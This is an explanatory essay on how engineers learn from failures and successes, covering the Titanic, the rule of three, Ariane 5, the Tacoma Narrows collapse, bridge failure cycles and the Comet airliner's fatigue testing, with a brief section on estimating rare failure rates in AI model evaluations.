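# Learning from failure and from success in engineering and AI development

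## The argument, and what a success or a failure can show

In engineering, learning from failure means studying how bridges, ships, programs and other products have gone wrong, and using that knowledge to design better ones. Vitruvius was already writing about failed Greek and Roman buildings in the first century BC, and Galileo opened one of his books with a series of failures that engineers of his day could not explain. In *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) describe the systematic analysis of failures as a core principle of engineering, and say it has contributed to the low failure rates of aircraft, railways and nuclear reactors. But the software engineers they interviewed at a national space research centre mostly passed lessons on informally, and some of the same failures recurred.

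Henry Petroski (1942–2023), who taught civil engineering and history at Duke University, argued that failures advance a technology more than successes do, and that engineers who keep copying what has worked will eventually cause a disaster.

### Petroski's thesis

Petroski's interest in the subject began, according to a review by the computer scientist Alex Groce, when the walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed in 1981 and a neighbour asked him how such a thing could happen. He answered in *To Engineer Is Human* (1985). Its preface makes "the obviation of failure" the first objective of design, and its fifth chapter is titled "Success is foreseeing failure". On this view, a designer lists the ways a thing might fail and finds an answer to each. In an interview for Scientific American's *Is It Possible to Build an "Unsinkable" Ship?*, Petroski described how this is done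 for a ship. The engineers suppose a hole of a given size in the hull and calculate how much water would come in. They can always suppose a bigger hole, so the procedure has no natural end.

*Success through Failure* (2006) adds the warning about imitation. Murray State University Libraries' *Success Through Failure by Henry Petroski* paraphrases the book as saying that nothing leads more surely to failure than modelling designs solely on past successes. Petroski sometimes dropped the qualification "solely", as when he told the trade publication BuildingGreen that "Successes don't teach you anything". The qualified claim is much easier to defend.

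Petroski's favourite illustration was a Titanic that missed the iceberg in April 1912. He imagined this in *Success Through Failure*, an article he wrote for a NASA magazine when his book of the same name had just come out. The ship would have gone on crossing the Atlantic without incident, and its reputation as unsinkable would have grown. Rival companies would have used it as a model for their own ships, which they would have wanted to be larger, cheaper and sleeker, with lighter hulls and fewer lifeboats. All of these ships would have had the same unnoticed weakness, and eventually one of them would have met an iceberg.

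In this story, the safe crossings hide a flaw and also encourage people to remove whatever protection the original had. The first effect follows logically, but the second is a prediction about how shipowners behave, which an imagined history cannot establish. Petroski supported that prediction with real sequences of designs, above all the suspension bridges that ended with the collapse at Tacoma Narrows in 1940. There is some evidence that success had already made seamen confident. Popular Science's *A Model Disaster* (2012) reports that the German liner Kronprinz Wilhelm hit an iceberg in 1907 and suffered minor damage. In the same year Edward Smith, later the Titanic's captain, declared that he could not imagine any condition which would cause a ship to founder.

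### Four terms

A failure is an outcome in which a system does not do what it was meant to do, or does harm. Failures range from a broken test piece to a disaster that kills many people. A success is an outcome that met its stated aim, even if luck or hidden damage was involved. This definition is deliberately broad because much of the dispute is about successes that were partly due to luck.

A near miss is an event that could have been a disaster but for chance or a late correction. On 20 September 1911 the British warship HMS Hawke rammed the Olympic, the Titanic's sister ship, and tore an opening 11 metres long in its side. Two lower compartments flooded, but the Olympic made it back to port. Scientific American suggests that its return may have added to the belief that such ships could not sink. Petroski thought the builders should have taken the collision as a warning. Both readings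 fit the same facts, as is typical of near misses.

The margin of safety is the amount by which a system's strength exceeds the demand on it. Engineers often express the same idea as a ratio, called the factor of safety. A beam that breaks at 30 tonnes and carries 10 has a factor of safety of 3.

### Surprise

One reason to think that failures teach more than successes is that they are usually more surprising. Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures this surprise in bits. An outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information, so a certainty carries none and a fair coin toss carries one. If engineers expect a system to succeed with probability 0.95, a success carries about 0.07 bits and a failure about 4.3 bits, nearly sixty times as much. Even after weighting each outcome by its probability, failures supply about three quarters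 of the information expected from a trial (0.22 bits out of 0.29).

Bits measure how surprising an outcome was, which is not quite the same as how much anyone learned about the design. A second calculation comes closer to measuring what was learned. Suppose a design is equally likely to be sound, failing once in 1,000 uses, or flawed, failing once in 10. The overall chance of success on the next use is again about 0.95. If the use succeeds, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the design is sound from 50% to about 53%. If it fails, the probability that the design is flawed rises from 50% to 99%. It would take about 44 successes in a row to raise the probability that the design is sound to 99%.

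This asymmetry is real, but it arises because success was expected, not because failure is inherently more informative. If a team gives the first flight of a new rocket a one-in-five chance of success, a crash carries 0.3 bits of information and a safe flight carries 2.3. The crash would barely change the team's minds because they already thought it was likely. At even odds, the two outcomes are equally informative.

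So the thesis holds best for mature technologies that people already trust, such as ocean liners in 1912, and is weakest at the frontier, where nobody has yet shown that the technology can work at all. Petroski's own account of how errors arise supports this. He told the online magazine Faith & Leadership that overconfidence tends to come in a climate of success, when no bridges are falling and engineers begin to think they have finally figured the problem out.

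### Margins

Engineers also care about how close a successful design came to failing, which the amount of surprise does not measure. A structure's survival under a load shows that its strength exceeds that load, but not by how much.

NASA's work on the hydrogen tank of its Space Launch System, a large Moon rocket, shows the difference. NASA and Boeing engineers first ran 37 tests on a test version of the tank, simulating the stresses of liftoff and flight. They found no cracks, buckling or breaks, and qualified the design for flight. So they knew the tank could withstand every load they had applied. To find its limit, they then tested it to failure in December 2019, loading it until it broke. NASA reported that the tank withstood more than 260% of expected flight loads over five hours before it buckled and ruptured. The engineers then had a measured strength to compare with their computer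 models' predictions.

A design's factor of safety matters when somebody copies the design. Two bridges could have identical records after carrying the same traffic for twenty years, even if one has three times the strength it needs and the other has 1.05 times. If an engineer copies the stronger bridge with 10% less strength, the copy still has 2.7 times the strength it needs. The same reduction leaves a copy of the weaker bridge with 0.945 times the strength it needs, so it falls down. Petroski wrote in *Design Paradigms* (1994), quoted in Today in Science History's *Henry Petroski Quotes*, that the true factor of safety is unknown when the ultimate mode of failure is unknown, so a successful design can be a worse guide to extrapolation than a failed one.

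The Olympic's return to port showed that a ship of her class could stay afloat with two compartments flooded, but not that one could survive more extensive flooding. The iceberg flooded six of the Titanic's sixteen compartments. As the bow sank, water spilled over the tops of bulkheads that did not reach high enough, and one compartment filled after another.

NASA's engineers meant to break the tank, so the test was a success although the tank failed, and nobody was killed. Engineers can therefore learn from failure without an accident. But a test to failure measures the strength of only one specimen under one kind of loading, and a tank with a bad weld, or one that had flown many times, might give way earlier. NASA proposed to use the result to make later tanks lighter. Petroski feared the same step in the Titanic's imitators, but NASA's designers knew how much excess strength the tank had.

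### Failure-free records

For many systems, testing to failure is impossible or unethical. The available evidence is a failure-free record, a run of trials without a failure that is offered as evidence that the next trial will be safe. Statisticians have worked out how strongly such a record supports that conclusion.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, give the example of a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors. It moves low-risk patients to ordinary beds, and after six months and 100 patients nobody has had a cardiac arrest. How high could the risk still be? Call the chance of an arrest *p* for each patient, and assume that the patients are independent of one another. The chance that all *n* patients escape harm is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This shrinks as *p* grows, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record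 would turn up only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 100 patients the bound is 3% (the exact figure is 2.95%). Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when many were reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

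Under the rule, demonstrating high reliability takes many trials. Claiming a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires 3,000 trials without a failure, and claiming a rate below one in a million requires three million.

One fair objection to using the rule on its own is that it gives a worst case that the data do not exclude, while the most plausible risk is usually much lower. For the 100 patients, a formula that Quigley and colleagues propose as a best estimate gives 0.4%. People also usually know something about the risk before the first trial. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new contrast agent for X-ray images that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and if a doctor assumes beforehand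 that the new one is probably similar, the 95% bound after the same 167 patients falls to 0.11%.

Winkler and his co-authors also found that the upper limit given by the rule of three, though it looks cautious, can understate a danger. Smith's newborn daughter was the first child to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. Using that upper limit in Bayes' rule gives a 1.8% chance that the girl had the disorder. With their own, lower estimate of the false-positive rate, Winkler and his co-authors got 5.3%, almost three times as high.

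These refinements all still assume that the trials are independent and share one failure rate. A hundred runs of a program on the same input count as one trial. The rule also assumes that somebody recorded every failure. If failed cases are missing from the sample, any conclusion drawn from the rest suffers from survivorship bias.

Even an honest and complete record may contain no test of what matters. A hundred safe crossings by Petroski's imaginary Titanic would have put the bound on her chance of sinking at 3% per voyage. They would have been still weaker evidence about icebergs, because voyages on which a ship meets no iceberg do not test her hull against one. Software testers have the same problem. Salako and Zhao (2022) point out in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that a long run of successes may have a pessimistic explanation, such as an error in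 generating test cases that keeps the tests from reaching the inputs on which the program fails. More tests of the same kind will not remove that doubt, so the assessor needs evidence from another source.

#### When the design or its use changes

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the system that produced the record, under the conditions it ran in. If either changes, there is a new failure rate to estimate, and *n* is zero for that rate until new trials begin. Engineers may have good reasons to think that the old and new rates are close, but those reasons have to come from an understanding of the system, not from the count of past successes.

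The Ariane 5 rocket is the standard example. Its designers took over the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's attitude and movement, from the Ariane 4. The system had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches, as the journalist Tim Furniss reported after the accident, but nobody had tested how it would perform in the Ariane 5's different launch profile. If the 57 launches had counted as trials for the new rocket, the rule would have put its failure rate at no more than about 5%. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. According to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, both of the rocket's inertial reference systems had failed simultaneously. The backup therefore didn't help, and it would also have been wrong to treat the two units as independent.

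When a program fails during a long acceptance test, its developers usually fix the fault and start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright showing that this is less cautious than keeping the failure and the earlier successes in the record. Under the more cautious approach, developers decide how many more tests the program must pass by assuming that the repair left its reliability unchanged. Developers who start again from zero are assuming, before they have shown it, that the repair worked and did no new damage.

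For AI systems, trials differ from use mostly in scale. Developers rely on evaluations, which are tests that measure what a model can do or how it behaves. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that an evaluation typically contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. By the rule of three, a model that handles 1,000 queries without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%. At a billion similar queries a day, that would be three million daily failures. The true number should be far smaller, because ordinary users mostly ask tamer things than testers do, but the evaluation alone cannot show that.

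Their remedy gets more information out of successes. Instead of recording only whether a model gave a harmful answer to a query, they estimated the probability that it would, which is often small but above zero even where the model refuses nearly every time. They took the ten highest probabilities, fitted a curve to them, and extrapolated to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The models were from 2024, and the method assumes that the test queries resemble the later ones. Still, it measures a safety margin without waiting for something to break, which suggests that a pass can teach much more when somebody measures how near the system came to failing.

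### What a failure leaves open

Petroski liked to describe a design as a hypothesis. In a lecture reported in Northwestern Engineering's *Success and Failure in Engineering*, he said that each safe crossing by his imaginary Titanic would "further confirm that hypothesis" that the ship was unsinkable. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that no number of observations can prove a universal statement, while a single contrary one can refute it. "This ship will survive any collision" is a universal statement, so no number of safe crossings can prove it, but one sinking after a collision would disprove it.

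Popper's asymmetry only partly supports Petroski, for a reason the French physicist Pierre Duhem had identified a generation earlier. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem observed that a physicist never derives a prediction from one hypothesis alone, but also relies on other theories, including those that explain how the instruments work. The prediction *O* follows from the hypothesis *H* together with assumptions *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on up to *Aₖ*. If *O* turns out false, the experiment shows that at least one of these is false, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". With nine assumptions besides the hypothesis, any of ten statements could be false, in 1,023 possible combinations.

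One of Duhem's examples is the theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Newton's version implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the two speeds and found that light is slower in water. His colleague François Arago took this to refute the projectile hypothesis. Duhem replied that the experiment contradicted Newton's system as a whole, and that physicists could probably have kept the projectiles and instead changed an assumption about how matter acts on them.

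Petroski said in the Faith & Leadership interview that failures offer real lessons because "there's no ambiguity. When something fails, it failed." He was right that the failure itself is unambiguous, but its cause is often unclear, as with the Titanic. Petroski thought the low bulkheads were probably the ship's greatest flaw, but he also mentioned the lack of a double hull, rivets made of poor iron from hurriedly recruited suppliers, and a design that anticipated head-on collisions but not a scrape along the side. Analysts who studied samples from the wreck decades later suggested that rivets and steel plates may have given way. A shipbuilder who knew in 1912 only that the ship had sunk could not have said which of these flaws to fix, or whether fixing one would have been enough.

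Engineers are often better placed to find a fault than Duhem's physicist. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must guess at an ailment from disorders of the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and examine every wheel. An accident investigator with wreckage and flight data can do some of the watchmaker's work, but still has to use judgement. For example, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996) noticed a second anomaly in the flight. From 22 seconds after the start, the hydraulic pressure that moved the main engine's nozzle varied. The board had to decide whether these variations had contributed to the loss, and it concluded that they had not.

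Finding the fault still does not supply a design that works. Suppose that exactly one of twenty candidate designs will work, and an engineer has no idea which. A failed trial rules out one candidate, a gain of 0.07 bits, while a successful trial identifies the right one and gains 4.3 bits. For a trusted system, the two figures are swapped. Anyone attempting something for the first time is in this engineer's position, as railway engineers were in the mid-nineteenth century. Wind had wrecked many suspension bridges, and British engineers inferred that the type could not carry trains. John Roebling studied the same wrecks and inferred that it needed heavier and stiffer decks. The failures were compatible with both conclusions, and the question was settled only when Roebling's suspension bridge across the Niagara Gorge carried trains and stayed up.

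## Suspension bridges from Niagara to Tacoma Narrows

Roebling studied the wrecks of earlier suspension bridges before he built his own at Niagara. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, by Washington State's transport department (WSDOT), lists ten suspension bridges in Europe and the United States that windstorms destroyed or badly damaged between 1818 and 1889. Petroski wrote in American Scientist (2004) that Roebling saw wind as the greatest threat to such bridges. Roebling half apologised for dwelling on failures, and said he only meant to show "how much caution is necessary" in building suspension bridges.

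A hanging cable changes shape whenever the load on it moves, and a light deck moves with it. In a lecture reported by Northwestern Engineering, Petroski listed Roebling's remedies as weight, stiffness, trusses and stays. A heavy deck is harder for the wind to lift. Trusses, deep frameworks of triangles along the deck, make it stiff. Stays are straight wires that hold the deck to the towers above or to the ground below. Kennedy, in *Suspension Bridge Niagara Falls*, counts 64 stays above the floor of Roebling's Niagara bridge and 56 beneath it. The bridge spanned 821 feet, with a railway on top and a carriage road underneath. It opened to trains in March 1855 and served for 42 years, until trains grew too heavy for it, according to a reader's letter in ENR's *Niagara River Bridges*.

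Further down the river, Edward Serrell had finished a lighter suspension bridge in 1851. It stood for thirteen years with wind cables under its deck. In 1864 he removed the cables during an ice jam, and a storm blew the bridge down before he had replaced them, according to STRUCTURE magazine, a journal for structural engineers.

### The case for slimmer decks

American designers went on building stiff bridges for half a century. The Williamsburg Bridge in New York, finished in 1903, had a stiffening truss 40 feet deep. Designers then acquired a theory they could use to calculate how much of this steel to leave out. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* (Griggs, 2022) traces the theory to the Austrian engineer Josef Melan. Leon Moisseiff, an engineer for the City of New York, applied it to the Manhattan Bridge of 1909, whose truss was only 25 feet deep.

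The older method of calculation ignored the way a cable shifts under traffic. Melan's deflection theory took account of the shift, and of the fact that a cable already pulled tight by a heavy bridge resists it. In modern notation, the bending that the truss has to withstand at any point is

*M* = *M*₀ − *hy* − (*H* + *h*)*v*

Here *M*₀ is the bending that traffic would cause if there were no cable, *y* is how far the cable hangs below the tower tops, and *v* is how far the deck sinks under the traffic. *H* is the horizontal pull in the cable from the bridge's own weight, and *h* is the extra pull from the traffic. The older method left out the last term. In a long, heavy bridge *H* is very large, so the last term cancels much of the bending and the truss can be much smaller. A flatter cable also raises *H*. A sag of a twelfth of the span gives 20% more horizontal pull than a sag of a tenth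 under the same weight.

This equation gives the position where a bridge settles under a steady load. It does not include time or wind speed. Designers allowed for wind, but they treated it as a steady sideways push.

Othmar Ammann's George Washington Bridge opened in New York in 1931 with the longest span in the world and no stiffening truss, and it was a success. The table shows the bridges that followed. The dimensions come mostly from WSDOT, which lists a 36-foot girder for the George Washington Bridge although the bridge opened without one.

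| Bridge | Opened | Main span (ft) | Width (ft) | Span ÷ width | Girder or truss depth (ft) | Span ÷ depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | 1931 | 3,500 | 106 | 33 | none | – |
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 4,200 | 90 | 47 | 25 | 168 |
| Bronx-Whitestone | 1939 | 2,300 | 74 | 31 | 11 | 209 |
| Tacoma Narrows, first design | never built | 2,600 | 39 | 67 | 25 | 104 |
| Tacoma Narrows, as built | 1940 | 2,800 | 39 | 72 | 8 | 350 |

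Clark Eldridge, an engineer for Washington State, drew the first design for Tacoma Narrows and put its cost at $11 million. Federal officials thought this was too much. Moisseiff offered to do it for under $7 million, and replaced Eldridge's trusses with solid steel girders 8 feet deep. Eldridge's bridge would have been almost as narrow, so the main difference between the two designs is the depth of the deck. WSDOT reports that engineers who have studied Eldridge's design think his bridge would still be standing.

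Designers had been trimming suspension bridges for thirty years, as one would expect from Petroski's general argument, but the last cut, at Tacoma Narrows, was by far the largest. Moisseiff went well beyond anything that had already worked, partly because he was confident and partly because money was short.

Three engineers reviewed Moisseiff's plans in August 1938. They had no time to check the stresses, but declared "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff". They also cited the George Washington Bridge as a striking demonstration that a bridge could do without a stiffening truss. They reasoned that what mattered was a bridge's weight relative to its traffic, and a two-lane bridge carries little traffic. But the George Washington's deck weighed 31,000 pounds per foot and Tacoma's under 6,000, and lighter traffic does not reduce the wind. Another reviewer recommended widening the bridge if the cost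 was reasonable, but the state went ahead without doing so.

According to WSDOT, Tacoma's engineers heard rumours in the summer of 1939, before any of the deck was in place, that waves were running along the new Bronx-Whitestone Bridge. Wind had also moved the decks of the Golden Gate and Thousand Islands bridges. All three counted as successes because they were standing, but anyone who had measured their movements could have seen that the margin of safety was shrinking.

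### The collapse

The Tacoma deck began to rise and fall in the wind while workers were still laying it. After the bridge opened on 1 July 1940, drivers came for the ride and called the bridge Galloping Gertie. Cables that tied the side spans to the ground snapped in the first windstorm. Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, tested a 54-foot model and proposed rounded fairings to smooth the airflow past the girders. Hardly anyone thought the bridge was in danger. Even Eldridge, who had opposed the design, told a newspaper that the bouncing did not affect its strength or safety. Four months of vertical movement gave him no reason to change his mind, and a federal board of inquiry later found no evidence that it had damaged the structure.

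On the morning of 7 November the wind reached 42 miles an hour. The deck was rippling up and down about 38 times a minute when, shortly after ten o'clock, it suddenly began to twist, tilting up to 45 degrees to each side. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015) gives the rate of twisting as 12 cycles a minute. At 11:02 a 600-foot length of roadway fell into the water, and most of the rest of the main span followed six minutes later. The only casualty was a dog in an abandoned car.

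The designers had allowed for winds of 120 miles an hour, according to an engineering review in STRUCTURE magazine. The steady pressure of wind rises with the square of its speed, so the wind that destroyed the bridge pressed on it with only about an eighth of the force they had planned for.

Two days later the New York Times explained the collapse as resonance, and physics textbooks repeated this for decades. Resonance needs an outside force that repeats at the structure's natural rate, as when someone pushes a child on a swing. The wind at Tacoma had no such rhythm. Swirls of air, called vortices, do peel off an obstacle at a regular rate of roughly *SU*/*D*, where *U* is the wind speed, *D* the depth of the obstacle and *S* a number that depends on its shape. With an 8-foot girder, a 42-mile-an-hour wind and the magazine's value of 0.11 for *S*, this gives about 50 vortices a minute, four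 times the rate at which the deck was twisting.

In 1991, K. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan corrected the textbook explanation of the bridge's motion. Scanlan recalled in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (2002) that they had described it as a self-excited twisting oscillation. The twisting deck changed the airflow around it, and the changed airflow pushed the deck further in the direction it was already turning. The wind supplied the energy, and the deck's own movement set the rhythm. A violin string vibrates under a steadily moving bow for the same reason, and *Self-oscillation* (2011), a review of such motions, covers both.

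Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reduce this to one equation for the angle of twist *θ*:

*θ*″ + (*b* − *a*)*θ*′ + *ω*²*θ* = 0

The structure's natural damping, *b*, takes energy out of the motion. The wind's push, *a*, puts energy in and grows with wind speed, and *ω* is the natural rate of twisting. The size of the swings changes as *e* raised to the power (*a* − *b*)*t*/2. If *b* is larger than *a*, any twist dies away. Once the wind is strong enough for *a* to exceed *b*, each twist is larger than the last, until other forces limit the motion or something breaks. A faster wind makes this self-excited twisting worse, whereas it can calm a resonating structure because its pushes no longer match the structure's natural rate.

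As Duhem would have expected, the collapse alone was not enough to establish its cause, and engineers still disagree about why the twisting started so suddenly. The federal board thought a slipping clamp on the north cable probably set it off, but *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) cites a mathematician's judgement that there is no consensus.

### What engineers forgot and what they changed

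The board reported in March 1941 that the bridge was "well designed and built to resist safely all static forces". Griggs prints its conclusions in the second part of his account, STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*. The engineers had met the accepted standard, but it did not cover the dynamic effects of wind that destroyed the bridge.

Roebling's generation had known about that force. Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering at Columbia University, published a history of suspension bridges wrecked by wind and wrote that the difficulties "had simply been forgotten". According to WSDOT, the leading designers of the 1930s blamed the old failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. The board said instead that engineers had not realised that forces which had wrecked much shorter and lighter bridges could affect one as large as Tacoma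 Narrows. On either account the records survived, but engineers no longer believed they applied to modern bridges. Roebling's success probably contributed, because his trusses and stays had worked so well that later designers seldom saw what they were for.

The replacement bridge opened in 1950 with open trusses 33 feet deep and deck gratings that let air through. An advisory board of leading engineers studied wind on suspension bridges from 1942 to 1954, as ASCE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridges* recounts, while Farquharson's university tested models in a wind tunnel. Engineers continued to use deflection theory for static loads. The United States government now requires a wind-tunnel test for every bridge it helps pay for.

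In 1971 Scanlan and a student, John Tomko, published a way to measure the forces that a bridge deck's own motion produces, using a model of one section of the deck. Before building a bridge, engineers can use these measurements to calculate the wind speed at which it would become unstable. Scanlan wrote in 2002 that nobody had reported a comparable catastrophe since the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940. He also judged the Golden Gate Bridge only marginally stable in a cross wind, even after its owners added bracing in about 1955.

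The collapse prompted this research but supplied only some of the knowledge. By the late 1930s aircraft engineers had a sound mathematical theory of wing flutter that bridge designers had not used. That theory would not have been enough by itself. When one researcher applied it directly to Tacoma after the war, Scanlan thought this was a mistake, because air flows quite differently around a blunt deck than around a wing. Bridge engineers therefore had to get their numbers from tests on models.

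### A failure every thirty years?

Paul Sibly, a doctoral student at the University of London, and his supervisor A. C. Walker saw Tacoma as one of a series. The forensic engineer Sean Brady summarises their 1977 study in Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle*. They examined 143 accidents and picked out failures in which an established type of bridge had turned out to have an unexpected weakness:

- 1847: the Dee Bridge in Britain, built of cast-iron girders
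- 1879: the Tay Bridge in Scotland, a truss bridge that fell in a storm with a train on it
- 1907: the Quebec Bridge, a cantilever that collapsed during construction and killed 75 workers
- 1940: Tacoma Narrows
- 1970: the Milford Haven Bridge in Wales and the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne, both made of steel box girders and both under construction

Sibly and Walker argued that, for each type of bridge, some factor that hardly mattered in the early examples became decisive as spans grew. By then, designers had forgotten the reasons behind their methods and "their limits of validity". The Dee Bridge is an example of misplaced trust in past success. The government inspector disliked its form of construction, but virtually admitted that he had passed it because so many similar bridges seemed successful.

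Sibly and Walker suggested that thirty years might be long enough for a communication gap to open between one generation of engineers and the next. The details of the failures fit this suggestion less well. Wind had last brought down a major suspension bridge in 1889, fifty-one years before Tacoma. Moisseiff had himself introduced deflection theory to American bridges in 1909, so he was extending his own method rather than an inherited one. None of the Tay Bridge's spans was longer than engineers of the time were used to, and the president of the inquiry called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained".

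The dates are regular, with gaps of 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. If the first and last dates are fixed and the other three fall at random between them, the chance that every gap is at least 28 years is (1 − 4 × 28/123)³, or about 1 in 1,400. But this assumes that nobody selected the five bridges from a larger set of accidents. If all 143 accidents had fallen at random between 1847 and 1970, there would be about 457,000 ways to choose the middle three, and more than 300 of those would leave every gap at least 28 years long.

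Sibly and Walker did not search through all those combinations. Petroski's account suggests that Sibly chose his four bridge types first and that the pair pointed out the timing later. Still, deciding which failures are major involves a lot of choice. Their list omits the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River, whose collapse in 1967 killed 46 people according to US Deadly Events' *1967 — Dec 15, Silver Bridge Collapse*. It also omits every American railway bridge of the nineteenth century, although Aldrich (1999) describes these as far more prone to disaster than British ones. Sibly and Walker offered the interval only as "a point for discussion" and said it might be coincidence.

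In 1993 Petroski predicted that the next major failure would come around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers directly to the deck. Spans of this type were growing quickly, and their cables had begun to vibrate unexpectedly in wind and rain.

By late 2004 no completed cable-stayed bridge had failed catastrophically. Petroski proposed that two footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, had fulfilled the prediction instead. The Passerelle swayed on its opening day in 1999, and the Millennium Bridge closed three days after it opened in June 2000. Their designers had allowed for the downward force of footsteps but not for the small sideways push that goes with it. When the decks began to sway, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance and made the swaying worse. This was another self-excited motion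 and a good example of a minor factor becoming decisive. The footbridges are much weaker support for the prediction, since neither was cable-stayed and neither fell down.

The forecast also became looser. In a 2006 article for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), Petroski wrote that the real successor to the 1970 failures might still be coming, a little late. When the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed the following year, he told Discover that 2007 "might still be in the range" (*The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*). He later excluded that bridge because its joining plates had been too thin and no new kind of behaviour was involved.

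Engineers may have prevented the failure Petroski expected by fitting dampers to cables that vibrated. He worried that the dampers were making them confident that they could fix any problem after construction. He predicted that the next failure would come around 2030, and still thought cable-stayed bridges were the most likely to fail. His prediction can test the theory only if someone decides in advance what kind of failure will count and how late it can come.

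## The Comet airliner and the Titan submersible: hulls worn by each successful trip

An airliner's cabin stretches slightly whenever the crew pressurise it, and the sea squeezes a submersible's hull on every dive. If the stresses are high enough, each trip does a little permanent damage, so even a hull that comes back safely is weaker than before. By contrast, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge moved for four months before it fell, and the federal board found no evidence that the movement had damaged it.

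The rule of three assumes that every trial carries the same risk, which isn't true of a hull that wears with each trip. Imagine a hull that is equally likely to break on any trip from the 901st to the 8,100th. From the 901st trip on, the risk rises with each safe trip because fewer possible breaking points remain, yet the rule's upper bound on the risk keeps falling. After 7,200 safe trips, the rule would put the risk of the next one at no more than 1 in 2,400. The true risk is 1 in 900, because only 900 possible breaking points remain.

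### Fatigue and the Comet's cabin

The Comet, built by the British company de Havilland, was the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It entered service with the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) on 2 May 1952. For its jet engines to be economical, it had to be light and cruise above 35,000 feet, twice as high as existing airliners. The cabin air therefore pushed outwards with a pressure of 8¼ pounds per square inch, about 50% more than in other aircraft. Most of this account comes from the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), which Lord Cohen wrote with the help of three technical assessors.

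The assessors explained in an appendix that metal fatigue can break a part under a repeated load, even though the part could carry a much larger steady load. In slides for its *Fuselage Structural Integrity Forum* (2011), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the damage as tiny cracks that grow under repeated loads and may end in fracture. The higher the stress, the fewer repetitions the part survives. Steel can bear a low enough repeated load indefinitely, but aluminium alloys generally cannot, so every flight uses up some of an aluminium cabin's life.

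Nobody can say exactly how long that life is, because parts made to the same drawing last for different numbers of cycles, a variation engineers call scatter. The assessors expected that, at high stress, the longest-lived specimens would last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived.

When de Havilland designed the Comet, aircraft engineers were beginning to worry about fatigue in wings, but not in cabins. British rules required designers to test a cabin to 1⅓ times its working pressure, and de Havilland tested sections of the Comet's cabin to twice its working pressure. The company believed a cabin that survived this undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service, and the Air Registration Board, which set the airworthiness rules for British airliners, agreed.

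### Why the fatigue test misled

By the middle of 1952, engineers had begun to doubt that a strength test was enough. De Havilland began fatigue tests on the cabin in July 1953, more than a year after the Comet began carrying passengers. The company used the 26-foot front section left over from the strength tests and applied the working pressure about 16,000 times. By September the section had withstood some 18,000 pressurisations in all, and then the skin cracked at the corner of a window.

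No Comet had yet made more than about 800 pressurised flights, and de Havilland wanted each cabin to last for 10,000. The company's engineers took the test result as proof of an ample margin. The test cabin had failed in the same place as cabins in service later would, but after far more cycles.

The main reason lies in what the strength tests had done to the metal. Investigators later estimated that the working pressure produced a stress of 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of the skin near a window corner. The alloy breaks at about 65,000. Doubling the pressure ought to have produced 86,000 and torn the section open, but it survived, because aluminium stretches before it breaks:

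1. As the pressure approached double its normal value, the metal at the window corners stretched permanently. The skin around them stretched too, but elastically, like a spring.
2. When the engineers let the pressure out, the surrounding skin returned to its original size and squeezed the corners, which were now slightly too long for their place.
3. The next time they applied the working pressure, it first had to undo this squeeze before it could pull the corners apart. The peak stress was therefore much lower than in a new cabin, and cracks took longer to form.

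Aircraft in service had never been pressurised this far, since BOAC's proving tests reached only 1⅓ times the working pressure. FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* calls the reuse of the test section the significant misstep. It attributes the section's longer life to cold-working, a change in the metal, whereas Cohen's assessors emphasised the redistribution of stress.

The assessors also thought overloading was only a partial explanation. De Havilland had closed the open end of the section with a stiff bulkhead quite near the windows, which might have changed the stresses around them. Robert Harper, the company's chief structural engineer, had known that overloading could prolong a specimen's life. He thought 16,000 cycles left such a large margin that this effect did not matter, and the court considered his reasoning reasonable given what engineers then knew.

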